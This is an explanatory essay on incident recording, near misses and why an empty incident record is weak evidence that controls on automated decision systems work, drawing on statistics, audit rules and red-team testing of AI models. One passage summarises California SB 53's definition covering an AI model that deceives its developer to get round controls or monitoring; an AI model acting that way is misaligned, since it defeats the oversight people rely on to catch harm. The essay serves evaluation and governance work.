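# Why a lack of recorded AI incidents does not prove that controls work, and how to review near misses

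## Incidents, near misses, anomalies and controls

An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes or largely determines decisions about people, money or actions. Public agencies use these systems to grant or refuse benefits, banks use them to score borrowers, and employers use them to sift job applications. Some of the decisions will be wrong, so the organisations add controls and keep an incident record, which lists the harmful events that the controls did not stop. They often cite an empty record as proof that the controls work. How much it proves depends on what they count as an incident and on whether anyone would have noticed one.

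The term "automated decision system" covers more than "AI system" does in European law. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU AI Act of 2024, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that only looks up an applicant's income in a fixed table infers very little and may not meet this definition, but it can refuse a claim just as wrongly as an AI system can.

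### Controls

A control is any check, limit, review or monitor meant to prevent, catch or correct a harmful error. A preventive control keeps the error out of the decision, such as an online form that rejects a birth date in the future. A detective control finds an error already in the system. For example, a nightly job might compare applicants' stated incomes with tax data and flag every mismatch. A corrective control repairs the result, as an appeal panel does when it overturns a wrongful refusal and orders back payment.

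Timing matters especially for detective controls. The nightly job prevents harm if it holds back refusal letters until a caseworker has looked at the mismatch, but if the same comparison runs only once a quarter, it finds people who have already gone without money.

A hazardous case is one that will end in a harmful error unless a control stops it. A control's effectiveness is the share it stops of the hazardous cases that reach it. An appeal panel stops none, however well it works, because the refusal has already harmed the applicant by the time the panel meets. Effectiveness doesn't count cases that bypass the control, so a check that catches 95 of the 100 hazardous cases sent to it is 95% effective even if staff route another 100 around it.

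### Events with and without harm

An incident is an event in which the system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a control prevented it or by chance. An anomaly is a logged departure from expected behaviour whose significance nobody yet knows.

"Incident" and "near miss" describe what happened, while "anomaly" describes how much the organisation has found out. An anomaly such as a strange log entry may later turn out to be an incident, a near miss or nothing at all. A wrongful refusal that nobody ever questions is still an incident, but it is missing from the incident record, which holds only events that the organisation has noticed, classed as incidents and written down.

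Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They count both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents, and distinguish these from "hazards" (conditions inside a system) and "situations" (hazards exposed to an outside environment).

### How databases and laws define an incident

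The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurs. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Its definitions draw on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a wrongly withheld benefit payment would qualify. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. It also includes much that is not a near miss, such as a design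 flaw that has yet to affect anyone.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes some events that caused no harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system averted the outcome. This would include a robot moving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down, because that safeguard is built into the system. The guide classifies harm that has yet to occur or be detected separately, as an "issue".

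Events are difficult to classify after the fact, even with a rule. In one set of 100 codings published by the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

The EU AI Act has no definition of "incident" on its own. It defines a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
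- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss produces none of these results, so it does not have to be reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives mild examples of incidents or malfunctions, such as misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected system behaviour, which become reportable only if a serious result follows. That result can be indirect, as in the draft's example of a lender who denies a loan because a credit score wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable. For fundamental rights, however, the Commission proposes that only significant interference on a large scale should be reportable, arguing that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. Providers of high-risk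 systems will have to report the incidents that meet these criteria. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to software that governs access to essential public services.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the largest AI models, uses the term "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, has four limbs. Three of them require harm:

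- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The remaining limb requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, when the deception occurs outside any test built to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act has since adopted the same definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

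These thresholds suit regulators, who need a manageable number of reports, and public databases, which need documented events. Neither purpose requires a full picture of how one organisation's controls perform, so a company can truthfully report no "serious incidents" in a year when its software wrongly refused many people.

### Four test cases

Suppose an applicant's monthly income is entered into a benefits system with an extra zero, and the system marks her valid claim for refusal. Three of the four cases below start from that error, and the fourth involves no error. The table assumes that the software counts as an AI system under each definition and that the database's editors have a public report of each event. The table omits SB 53 because none of the cases comes close to its thresholds.

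| Case | Classification by actual harm | OECD: Perset and Aranda | AI Incident Database: Atherton and McGregor | EU AI Act: European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled check catches the error | Near miss | Hazard | Probably not an incident | Not a serious incident |
| A clerk happens to know the applicant | Near miss | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Not a serious incident |
| An appeal reverses the refusal after two months | Incident | Incident | Incident | Probably not a serious incident |
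| An odd output proves correct | Anomaly only | Neither incident nor hazard | Not an incident | Not a serious incident |

When the nightly comparison with tax data holds back the refusal letter, the event is a near miss, because a control has stopped a hazardous case. The database would probably leave it out, because the comparison is a safeguard working as designed. That rule is reasonable for a public archive, but it is a poor fit for an organisation's own log because it would discard a direct record of a control working.

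Now suppose that the comparison misses the error, but a clerk posting the letters recognises the applicant's name, knows that she lost her job in the spring, and pulls the envelope out. This is also a near miss, but chance averted the harm. Nobody had designed the clerk's acquaintance with the applicant as a safeguard, even though Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows. The case resembles one of the guide's own examples, in which a bank employee steps in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam transfers money. Whoever logs a near miss should therefore record what prevented the harm, because "no harm done" could describe either the clerk's luck or a successful nightly check.

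If the letter goes out and an appeal panel reverses the refusal two months later, the event is an incident, because back payment does not undo two months of borrowing or missed rent. The case is a success for the appeals process, but it also belongs in the incident record, and an organisation may be tempted to leave it out. Under the Commission's draft, a single refusal like this would probably not be reportable because its scale is too small. The draft also excludes harm due to unexpected errors by a system's users, and whether a mistyped income falls under that exclusion is open to argument.

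In the remaining case, the system awards a part-time student almost twice the usual rate. A caseworker flags the award and finds that the amount is right because a rarely used disability rule applies. Nobody was at risk of harm, so the event was only an anomaly. It could count as an "incident or malfunction" under the Commission's draft, which lists unexpected behaviour as an example. The caseworker was still sensible to flag the award, because at the time they could not tell it from a real error.

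Real events can be harder to classify than these. If the appeal had taken two days instead of two months, the applicant might have lost only an afternoon on the telephone. Atherton and McGregor distinguish harm from "ordinary friction" but don't say where one becomes the other. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident, and how to count events, among the field's open problems. If one faulty form field causes 200 refusals, an agency could reasonably log one incident or 200. It should decide where the boundary lies and how to count before events occur, because choosing the rules afterwards would let it make the record almost as short as it likes.

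### From event to record

A wrongful refusal enters the incident record in four steps:

1. It happens: the system refuses a valid claim.
2. Someone notices that the refusal was wrong. This may be the applicant, a caseworker or an auditor, or a member of staff who reads an automated alert.
3. Someone classes it as an incident, and not as a complaint, a data correction or a routine appeal.
4. Someone writes it down in the record.

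Even with automated monitoring, people still have to notice some incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The figure excludes any incidents that both people and monitors missed.

The recording probability is the chance that an error which gets past the controls ends as an entry in the incident record. It is the product of the chances at the last three steps, each taken given that the step before it has happened:

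*r* = P(noticed) × P(classed as an incident, if noticed) × P(written down, if classed)

Modest losses at each step of reporting compound quickly. If people notice half of the wrongful refusals, class half of those as incidents and record four fifths of those incidents, then only 20% of wrongful refusals are recorded (*r* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2). A near miss has to pass through the same steps to be logged, and there is no injured person with a reason to complain.

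### An invented benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that decides 200,000 applications a year. One application in 1,000 contains an input error, such as the extra zero above, that leads to a wrongful refusal unless a control stops it. The agency's exposure is therefore 200,000 decisions a year, including 200 hazardous cases. The controls have nothing to stop in the other 199,800. Nobody at the agency knows how many applications contain such an error, or which ones.

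If every hazardous case reaches the controls, and the controls together stop a fraction *e* of them, the average number of wrongful refusals in a year is 200 × (1 − *e*). That is 2 refusals if the controls stop 99% of hazardous cases, 20 if they stop 90%, and 100 if they stop half.

The incident record has even fewer entries, 200 × (1 − *e*) × *r* on average. With controls that are 90% effective and a recording probability of 20%, the agency wrongly refuses 20 people and records 4 of them. It would also record 4 if its controls were 98% effective and its staff recorded every wrongful refusal, even though only 4 people would then lose their benefits.

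## Why an empty incident record is weak evidence

An organisation that cites its empty incident record as proof of working controls is relying on an argument with several unstated premises. In full, the argument runs:

1. The system met hazardous cases during the period.
2. If the controls had been failing, some of those cases would have got past them as errors.
3. At least some of those errors would have harmed someone.
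4. Someone would have noticed the harm, classed it as an incident and written it down.
5. The record is empty.
6. Therefore the controls were not failing.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the first five lines must accept the last. However, the record confirms only one of those five, that it is empty. Another, that failing controls let errors through, is true almost by definition. The organisation needs other evidence for the remaining three: that hazardous cases arrived, that the resulting errors would have done harm, and that staff would have recorded the harm.

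### Four explanations for an empty record

The controls may have worked. At the invented benefits agency, the nightly comparison with tax data would have held back the wrongful refusals, and caseworkers would have corrected the incomes before anyone lost money.

The record may also be empty because few hazardous cases arrived. If the tax office started sending income figures straight to the agency, applicants would no longer type them, and errors such as an extra zero would almost disappear. The record could then stay empty even if the nightly comparison had crashed in January and nobody had restarted it.

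Errors may also have got past the controls without causing harm. A clerk might recognise a name on an envelope, or an applicant might find a job and withdraw her claim the day before the system wrongly refuses it. The agency has no reason to expect the same luck next year.

Finally, people may have suffered harm that was never recorded. Some wrongly refused applicants borrow from relatives and never appeal. Others appeal, and staff reverse the refusal but log it as a data correction.

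Only the first explanation reflects well on the controls. All four can be partly true in the same year, so the agency needs a way to work out how much each contributes.

### The probability of an empty record

A decision adds an entry to the record only if the case is hazardous, the controls miss it, and someone records the resulting error. Let *h* be the share of decisions that are hazardous, *e* the effectiveness of the controls and *r* the recording probability. The chance that any one decision produces an entry is then *h* × (1 − *e*) × *r*, and *N* decisions produce *N* times that many entries on average. If the decisions are independent of one another and entries are rare, the chance of no entries at all is very close to

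P(empty record) = exp(−*N* × *h* × (1 − *e*) × *r*)

Here exp is the exponential function, and *e* is still control effectiveness, not the mathematical constant. An agency that averages one entry a year has a 37% chance of an empty year. With an average of three entries, the chance is 5%, and with 20 it is about 2 in a billion.

The term *e* is the share of hazardous cases that the controls stop, and the total has to include any cases that staff route around the controls. The term *r* has to include the chance that an escaped error does harm, because a harmless error is not an incident. That chance is close to 1 for wrongful refusals but may be small for other kinds of error.

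The formula includes all four explanations, but its result depends only on their product. Each of the four agencies below averages 0.2 entries a year, so each has an empty record in about 82% of years.

| Main reason for the empty record | Hazardous cases a year | Share the controls stop | Share of escaped errors that do harm | Share of harmful errors recorded | People harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
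| Good controls | 200 | 99% | 100% | 10% | 2 |
| Few hazardous cases | 2 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Luck | 200 | 80% | 1% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Poor recording | 200 | 80% | 100% | 0.5% | 40 |

The agency with poor recording harms 20 times as many people as the one with good controls, but their records look the same. Waiting longer would not help, because all four agencies would each keep adding an average of one entry every five years. An agency knows how many decisions it makes, but it has to estimate the other quantities from sources other than the incident record.

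The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often arrive together. If one faulty form field causes 200 refusals, the agency gets all of them in one year and none in most others. Empty years are then more common than the formula predicts, even when the controls are poor, so an empty record is usually weaker evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the same effect in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that a test finds nothing.

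### Comparing working and failing controls

An empty incident record is evidence that controls work only if such a record is more likely when they work than when they fail. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong that evidence is. If the ratio is 1, the empty record is no evidence either way.

The benefits agency has 200 hazardous cases a year. If its controls stop 99% of them, it wrongly refuses 2 people a year, but if they stop only 80%, it wrongly refuses 40.

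If the agency records half of its wrongful refusals, it averages 1 entry a year with the better controls and 20 with the worse ones. The chance of an empty record is then 0.37 with the better controls and about 2 in a billion with the worse ones. An empty record is about 180 million times as likely with the better controls, which makes it overwhelming evidence for them. But if the agency records only 1% of its wrongful refusals, the averages fall to 0.02 and 0.4 entries, and the chances of an empty record are 0.98 and 0.67. An empty record is then only about 1.5 times as likely with the better controls.

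| Recording probability | Chance of an empty record, controls 99% effective | Chance of an empty record, controls 80% effective | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 2 in a billion | 180 million |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.0003 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 45 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The likelihood ratio falls so steeply because it depends exponentially on the recording probability, *r*. The ratio is exp(38 × *r*), where 38 is the number of extra people the worse controls would harm in a year.

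Suppose a manager starts the year thinking that the two hypotheses are equally likely. After an empty year at a recording probability of 1%, the ratio of about 1.5 should raise her estimate of the chance that the better controls are in place from 50% to 59%. That is a small change for a whole year and 200,000 decisions.

The ratio she needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur derives the threshold for someone deciding whether to release an AI model, and the same reasoning applies here. If trusting failing controls is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence must favour the better controls by at least 100 to 1. The agency would reach that ratio in one empty year only if it recorded about 12% or more of its wrongful refusals.

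The share of hazardous cases has a similar effect. In one of Kaur's examples, testers run 520 prompts and find no harmful output. That result is only 1.3 times more probable if the model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 than if it is 1 in 1,000, but about 14 times more probable if the rate is 1 in 200 than if it is 1 in 100. A clean result is weak evidence about rare harms because even a fairly bad system would usually produce one.

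### When nobody knows the recording probability

The table above assumes that the probability of an incident being recorded is known, but in practice it rarely is. Even slight doubt about this probability can remove most of the evidence that an empty record provides.

If the manager is 90% sure that her agency records half of its wrongful refusals, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it records only 1%, she has to average over both possibilities to find the probability of an empty record. With the better controls the average is 0.43. With the worse controls it is 0.07, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility of poor recording. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6. It would have been 180 million if she had been certain that the agency recorded half of them.

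An empty record is also evidence of poor recording. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether each incident has a 50% or a 1% chance of being recorded, or whether the controls are 99% or 80% effective, and gives all four combinations an equal chance. After an empty year, she should raise the probability of the better controls from 50% to 67%, but the probability of the poorer recording from 50% to 82%. At a large agency, an empty record is often surprising because even good controls and decent recording would still leave an entry in most years.

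So far the probability of recording an error has been the same whether the controls work or fail. This may overstate the value of an empty record, because organisations often use the same tools to stop errors and to notice them. When the nightly comparison with tax data breaks, the agency stops fewer wrongful refusals and also loses its best way of detecting them. Suppose the agency records half of its errors when the comparison works. When the comparison breaks, the controls' effectiveness drops to 80% and the agency records only 1% of its errors. An empty record then has a probability of 0.37 with the working comparison and 0.67 with the broken one, which makes it evidence against the controls by a factor of about 1.8.

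Kaur asks AI developers to try their testing method on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and count how often the method reveals it, before they interpret a clean result. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish that rate, and without it nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is. A benefits agency could similarly check what share of known wrongful refusals ended up in its record.

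### Absence of evidence

An empty incident record does count for something, but the evidence it provides is often very weak. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this conclusion about absence of evidence in general in a 2009 paper, which rejects the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

Sober's main example is a search for fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, creatures intermediate in form between them may once have existed, and finding a fossil of one would support common ancestry. Sober asks whether failing to find such a fossil counts against common ancestry. He relies on the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

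Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary written before Sober's paper appeared in print, gives the argument in one line, where *E* is finding the fossil and *H* is common ancestry:

P(*E* | *H*) > P(*E* | not *H*) if and only if P(not *E* | *H*) < P(not *E* | not *H*)

The line holds because the chance of finding a fossil and the chance of not finding one add up to 1. The same is true of incident records. At a recording probability of 1%, the benefits agency has a 33% chance of at least one entry if its controls are 80% effective, and a 2% chance if they are 99% effective. The chances of an empty record are therefore 67% and 98%, so an empty record is evidence that the controls are the more effective ones. It would be evidence of worse controls only if failing controls made an entry less likely, as with the broken comparison above.

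Sober charitably interprets the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Strevens accepts the mathematics but finds this reading awkward, because it implies that statisticians repeat a slogan they know to be false. He suggests they mean that absence of evidence is usually not *objective* evidence, in the sense that informed people can't agree on how strong it is. The chance of missing a fossil depends on where the animal lived, how it died, whether its bones were preserved and whether anyone dug in the right place, and scientists will estimate each of these differently. They can all agree that an unsuccessful search counts against the animal's existence to some degree. But Strevens calls this agreement "worthless" without some agreement on how much it counts, because nobody can then say whether the animal never existed or the searchers did not look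 hard enough.

An agency and its critics may agree that an empty record favours working controls, even if one thinks the ratio is 2,000 and the other thinks it is 1.5. They disagree about the probability that an incident would be recorded, and rereading the record will not settle that. Strevens admits that his account has the extreme consequence that no unsuccessful search is ever scientific evidence of absence unless it covers every possible place. An agency need not accept this conclusion if it can measure how much it records.

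Strevens also excludes cases where the absence of a fossil is no evidence at all, because the expedition has not come back yet or its truck broke down on the way to the site. Similarly, if the incident reporting form was offline for the whole year, or the appeals office had not yet heard any cases in the period the record covers, there was no search, and the lack of entries is no evidence either.

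A single confirmed entry proves that at least one harmful error got past the controls, however unlikely it was to be recorded. It doesn't prove that the controls are bad, because even controls that are 99% effective let a few errors through. If each error has a 1% chance of being recorded, a single entry in the year is about 14 times more probable with the worse controls, so it is much stronger evidence against the controls than an empty record would be for them. If the chance is 50%, a single entry strongly favours the better controls, because the worse ones would have produced about 20. Kaur finds the same reversal for AI tests when harm is common enough that a bad model should have produced several harmful outputs.

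### When absence is strong evidence

People in several fields make good arguments from absence, and their examples suggest what an organisation would have to show to make one. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence to an 1895 article that credits it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. Some of his colleagues believed that the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the out-of-place boulders found there. Bell replied that such a sea would have left many kinds of traces all over the country, and that where some were missing, others would certainly turn up. He also considered and rejected the possibility that glaciers had later removed the traces.

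Drawing on Sober and on Efraim Wallach's work on similar arguments in archaeology, Brewer argues that absence is strong evidence only if people would very probably have found the thing had it existed. Wallach emphasises that stone tools and pottery survive for a long time and are easy to recognise. Some failures of a benefits system are also easy to detect. If the system paid nobody on payday, thousands of people would call by noon, so an agency with no record of a missed payday can be almost certain that none occurred. A wrongful refusal is harder to detect because it leaves only one disappointed applicant and a letter that looks like every correct refusal. If the agency also deletes refused applications after 90 days, the remaining evidence is gone before most people would think to look for it.

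Brewer also argues that absence can be worth taking seriously even when nobody expected to find much, because it gives researchers a reason to test their other assumptions. His example is a dispute over when the Earth's plates began to move. The geologist Robert Stern infers from the absence of certain rocks that the plates were not moving during one long period. Critics reply that erosion or heat may have destroyed the rocks. Stern points out that evidence of plate movement survives from before and after the gap, so it should have survived from the gap as well. His argument assumes that nothing unusual destroyed the evidence from the gap, and geologists can investigate that assumption.

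An agency could reason the same way about a year with no recorded incidents. If its record shows five wrongful refusals in 2023, none in 2024 and four in 2025, and staff used the same reporting process throughout, the empty year is more likely to reflect a real fall in harm than an empty year in a record with no entries. The agency should still check whether anything interrupted reporting in 2024, such as the absence of the caseworker who usually filed the reports. Brewer's approach treats the empty record as a reason to examine how incidents are recorded, which is more useful than treating it as proof or as meaningless, but it doesn't make the record stronger evidence.

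### The rule for financial auditors

Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem, and in the United States they have a strict rule about it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Auditors look for misstatements, which are wrong or missing figures in the accounts. They can test the controls meant to prevent misstatements, or they can check the figures directly, for example by asking a customer to confirm a debt. The standards call these direct checks "substantive procedures".

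Under a note to paragraph 23 of the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors who want evidence that a control is effective must test it directly. Its effectiveness "cannot be inferred from the absence of misstatements" that substantive procedures detect. The same note appeared in paragraph 23 of the standard's predecessor, *Auditing Standard No. 13*, which applied from the end of 2010. The latest amendments, which the board adopted in June 2024 for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, leave the note unchanged. A notice in the Federal Register lists changes to AS 2301 in paragraphs 10 and 48 to 50.

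An auditor who checks figures is actively looking for errors, while most incident records depend on somebody happening to notice one. If an active search that finds no errors is not enough to show that a control works, an empty incident record should usually be even weaker evidence.

As a statement about evidence, however, the rule is too strict. It conflicts with Sober's argument, because finding no misstatements does make effective controls somewhat more probable. It also has no exception for cases where this evidence is strong. Suppose an auditor knew that 200 errors had entered the accounts, that ineffective controls would have let 40 of them through, and that direct checks of the accounts would find half of any that remained. Finding no errors would then be overwhelming evidence that the controls worked, but the rule would still require a direct test of the controls.

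The PCAOB seems to recognise part of this. *AS 2201*, its separate standard for audits of the controls themselves, repeats the rule and adds that auditors should take the absence of misstatements into account when they assess risk to decide how much testing a control needs. An auditor who finds clean accounts may therefore have grounds to test less, but cannot skip the test. By contrast, a misstatement that the auditor does find may directly change their judgement of the controls. This difference resembles the one Strevens describes between finding a fossil and failing to find one.

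The rule is worth keeping for practical reasons. The strong case above depends on knowing how many errors entered the accounts and what share the checks would catch, and an auditor seldom knows either. Finding out would take much the same kind of work as testing the control, so an exception would save little effort. It would also be easy to abuse, because a company that wants a favourable report and an auditor who wants to finish on time could both persuade themselves that their clean result was strong evidence.

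The rule also matters because auditors who rely on a company's controls can do less direct checking of the figures. If clean figures were enough to justify relying on the controls, an auditor could reduce the checks after a clean year, find fewer errors as a result, and treat that as further proof that the controls worked. AS 2301 prevents this by directing auditors to assume the maximum risk of control failure unless they have sufficient evidence for a lower level.

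Auditors also judge controls by whether they could fail. AS 2201 defines a "material weakness" as a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A company can therefore have a material weakness in a year when its accounts are entirely correct. A benefits agency is asking the same kind of question when it wants to know whether its controls will protect next year's applicants.

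The rule is therefore sound in practice, even though it overstates the philosophical point. It applies well to automated decisions, since an agency usually knows less about its unrecorded errors than an auditor knows about misstated accounts. In its milder form, the rule allows the agency to use an empty record to decide which controls to test first, but the agency still has to test them.

### Which control deserves the credit

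Even a year that was truly harmless does not show which controls worked. Suppose that inspectors re-examined all 200,000 decisions and proved that the agency had wrongly refused nobody. That would rule out poor recording as the reason for the empty record. If the inspectors also established that 200 hazardous cases had arrived and that none had ended harmlessly by luck, the agency would know that its controls as a whole had prevented harm, but not which ones had done so.

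Most organisations have several controls in sequence. Suppose the agency has three: a check on the online form, the nightly comparison with tax data, and a caseworker's review of each refusal. Each control can stop only the hazardous cases that the earlier ones missed. The table shows three versions of the agency. In each version, the controls together stop 99% of the 200 hazardous cases.

| Version | Form check stops | Comparison stops | Caseworkers stop | Wrongful refusals a year | Without the comparison | Without the caseworkers |
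|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 80% | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 0% | 99% | 0% | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| C | 90% | 0% | 90% | 2 | 2 | 20 |

All three versions average 2 wrongful refusals a year, and each has a harmless year about one year in seven, so a harmless year doesn't help the agency tell which version it has. The differences matter when the agency changes its controls. Stopping the caseworkers' review to save resources would harm no additional applicants in version B, but it would raise wrongful refusals from 2 to 20 a year in version C. Switching off the comparison would make no difference in version C but would cause many more wrongful refusals in version B.

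A manager who looks only at results could easily cut a control that works. The caseworkers are the most expensive of the three controls, so after a harmless year they are an obvious place to save money. An agency may also make the opposite mistake and keep paying for a review that stops nothing, because every year with it has gone well.

The later controls are especially hard to judge. In version B, the comparison lets through only 2 hazardous cases a year, so the agency has almost no evidence of how well the caseworkers catch them. It would find out only if the comparison failed and 200 hazardous cases reached the caseworkers in a single year.

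This also supports the audit rule, which AS 2201 applies to each control the auditor selects, because clean accounts are compatible with many combinations of strong and weak controls. A log of which control stopped which case would help the agency much more than an empty incident record, because it would show that a particular control had caught something. It would not show how much that control had missed and left for the next one to catch. To learn that, the agency has to test the control on cases whose correct answer it already knows.

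## What a run of clean decisions can establish

The likelihood ratio compares two particular levels of control. An organisation may also want to know how high its error rate could be when it has seen no errors. Statisticians have a simple answer for the ideal case, where someone notices and records every harmful error, so an empty record means every decision was clean.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each decision has the same chance *p* of ending in a harmful error, and that decisions are independent of one another. The chance that *n* decisions in a row are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run would be very surprising if *p* were large. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

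*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for long runs the bound is very close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. A surgeon whose first 50 patients all survived can rule out only a death rate above about 6%.

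| To bound the error rate below | Clean decisions needed | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 0.0981 | 0.1034 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 0.00997 | 0.01003 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 0.0009997 | 0.0010017 |

"95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate at the bound would make at least one error in a run this long about 95% of the time. It does not mean a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. If 100 suppliers each sold a system with an error rate of 1 in 100, about 5 of the systems would make 299 decisions without an error. Anyone who wants a probability has to start with an opinion about how good the system is likely to be, as the manager did when she gave the better and worse controls equal chances.

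At the benefits agency, 200,000 clean decisions put the rate of wrongful refusals below 3 in 200,000, or an average of 3 a year. To put a similar bound on how often the controls fail, the agency has to count only the hazardous cases. If 200 of them arrived and the controls caught them all, the controls probably miss no more than 1.5% of hazardous cases. If only 2 arrived, the controls could be missing up to 78%.

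Adding upper bounds together also gives too high a bound on the total. Suppose the agency has ten offices, each with 20,000 clean decisions. Each office can rule out an average of more than 3 wrongful refusals a year. A manager who adds the ten bounds gets 30, but the pooled record gives 3. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because combining several of its bounds produces a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level.

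### When staff record only some errors

If the recording probability is *r*, a decision produces an entry with probability *p* × *r*. An empty record bounds that product below 3/*n*, so the bound on the error rate itself becomes

*p* < 3/(*n* × *r*)

| Recording probability | Highest average number of wrongful refusals a year that fits an empty record |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 15 |
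| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

The last figure is higher than the 200 hazardous cases the agency receives, so if each case that gets through has a 1% chance of being recorded, a year with an empty record does not rule out controls that stop nothing. Such controls would let through all 200 cases. Staff would record 2 of them on average, but the record would still be empty about 14% of the time.

More decisions can make up for poor recording, but halving the share of errors that staff record doubles the number of clean decisions needed. Bounding the error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean decisions if staff record every error, and about 300,000 if they record 1%. An agency that has only a rough idea of its recording probability should use the lowest plausible value. If it thinks the figure is between 5% and 50%, it should use 5%, which gives a bound of 60 wrongful refusals a year, whereas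 50% would give 6.

### Clean safety tests of AI models

Developers of AI models often cite clean results from red-team tests. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares a model with an unacceptable harm rate to one with half that rate, because halving is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. It assumes that the prompts are independent and that testers apply one fixed rule for what counts as harmful.

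The example uses 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests. For models with harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. This is the reciprocal of the earlier figure of 1.3, because Kaur puts the worse model in the numerator. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was the worse one should still see a 44% chance after the clean result. The same result gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and Kaur suggests that developers publish this bound.

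The test needs far fewer prompts when harm is common. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds that the model is the worse one, and a run of 458 cuts them to a tenth. AdvBench is big enough for both. At 1 in 1,000, the same two results take 1,386 and 4,602 prompts, and at 1 in 100,000 the tenfold cut takes about 460,000. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts in practice, and concludes that developers need another kind of evidence for harms that rare.

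Kaur also finds the harm rate at which a clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions. For a test of 520 prompts, it is 1.33 in 1,000, and a clean result is the stronger evidence only above that rate. At that rate, the worse model would produce about 0.7 harmful outputs on average in the whole test, so a clean result starts to outweigh one failure roughly when the worse model would probably have failed at least once. Doubling the number of prompts halves this rate.

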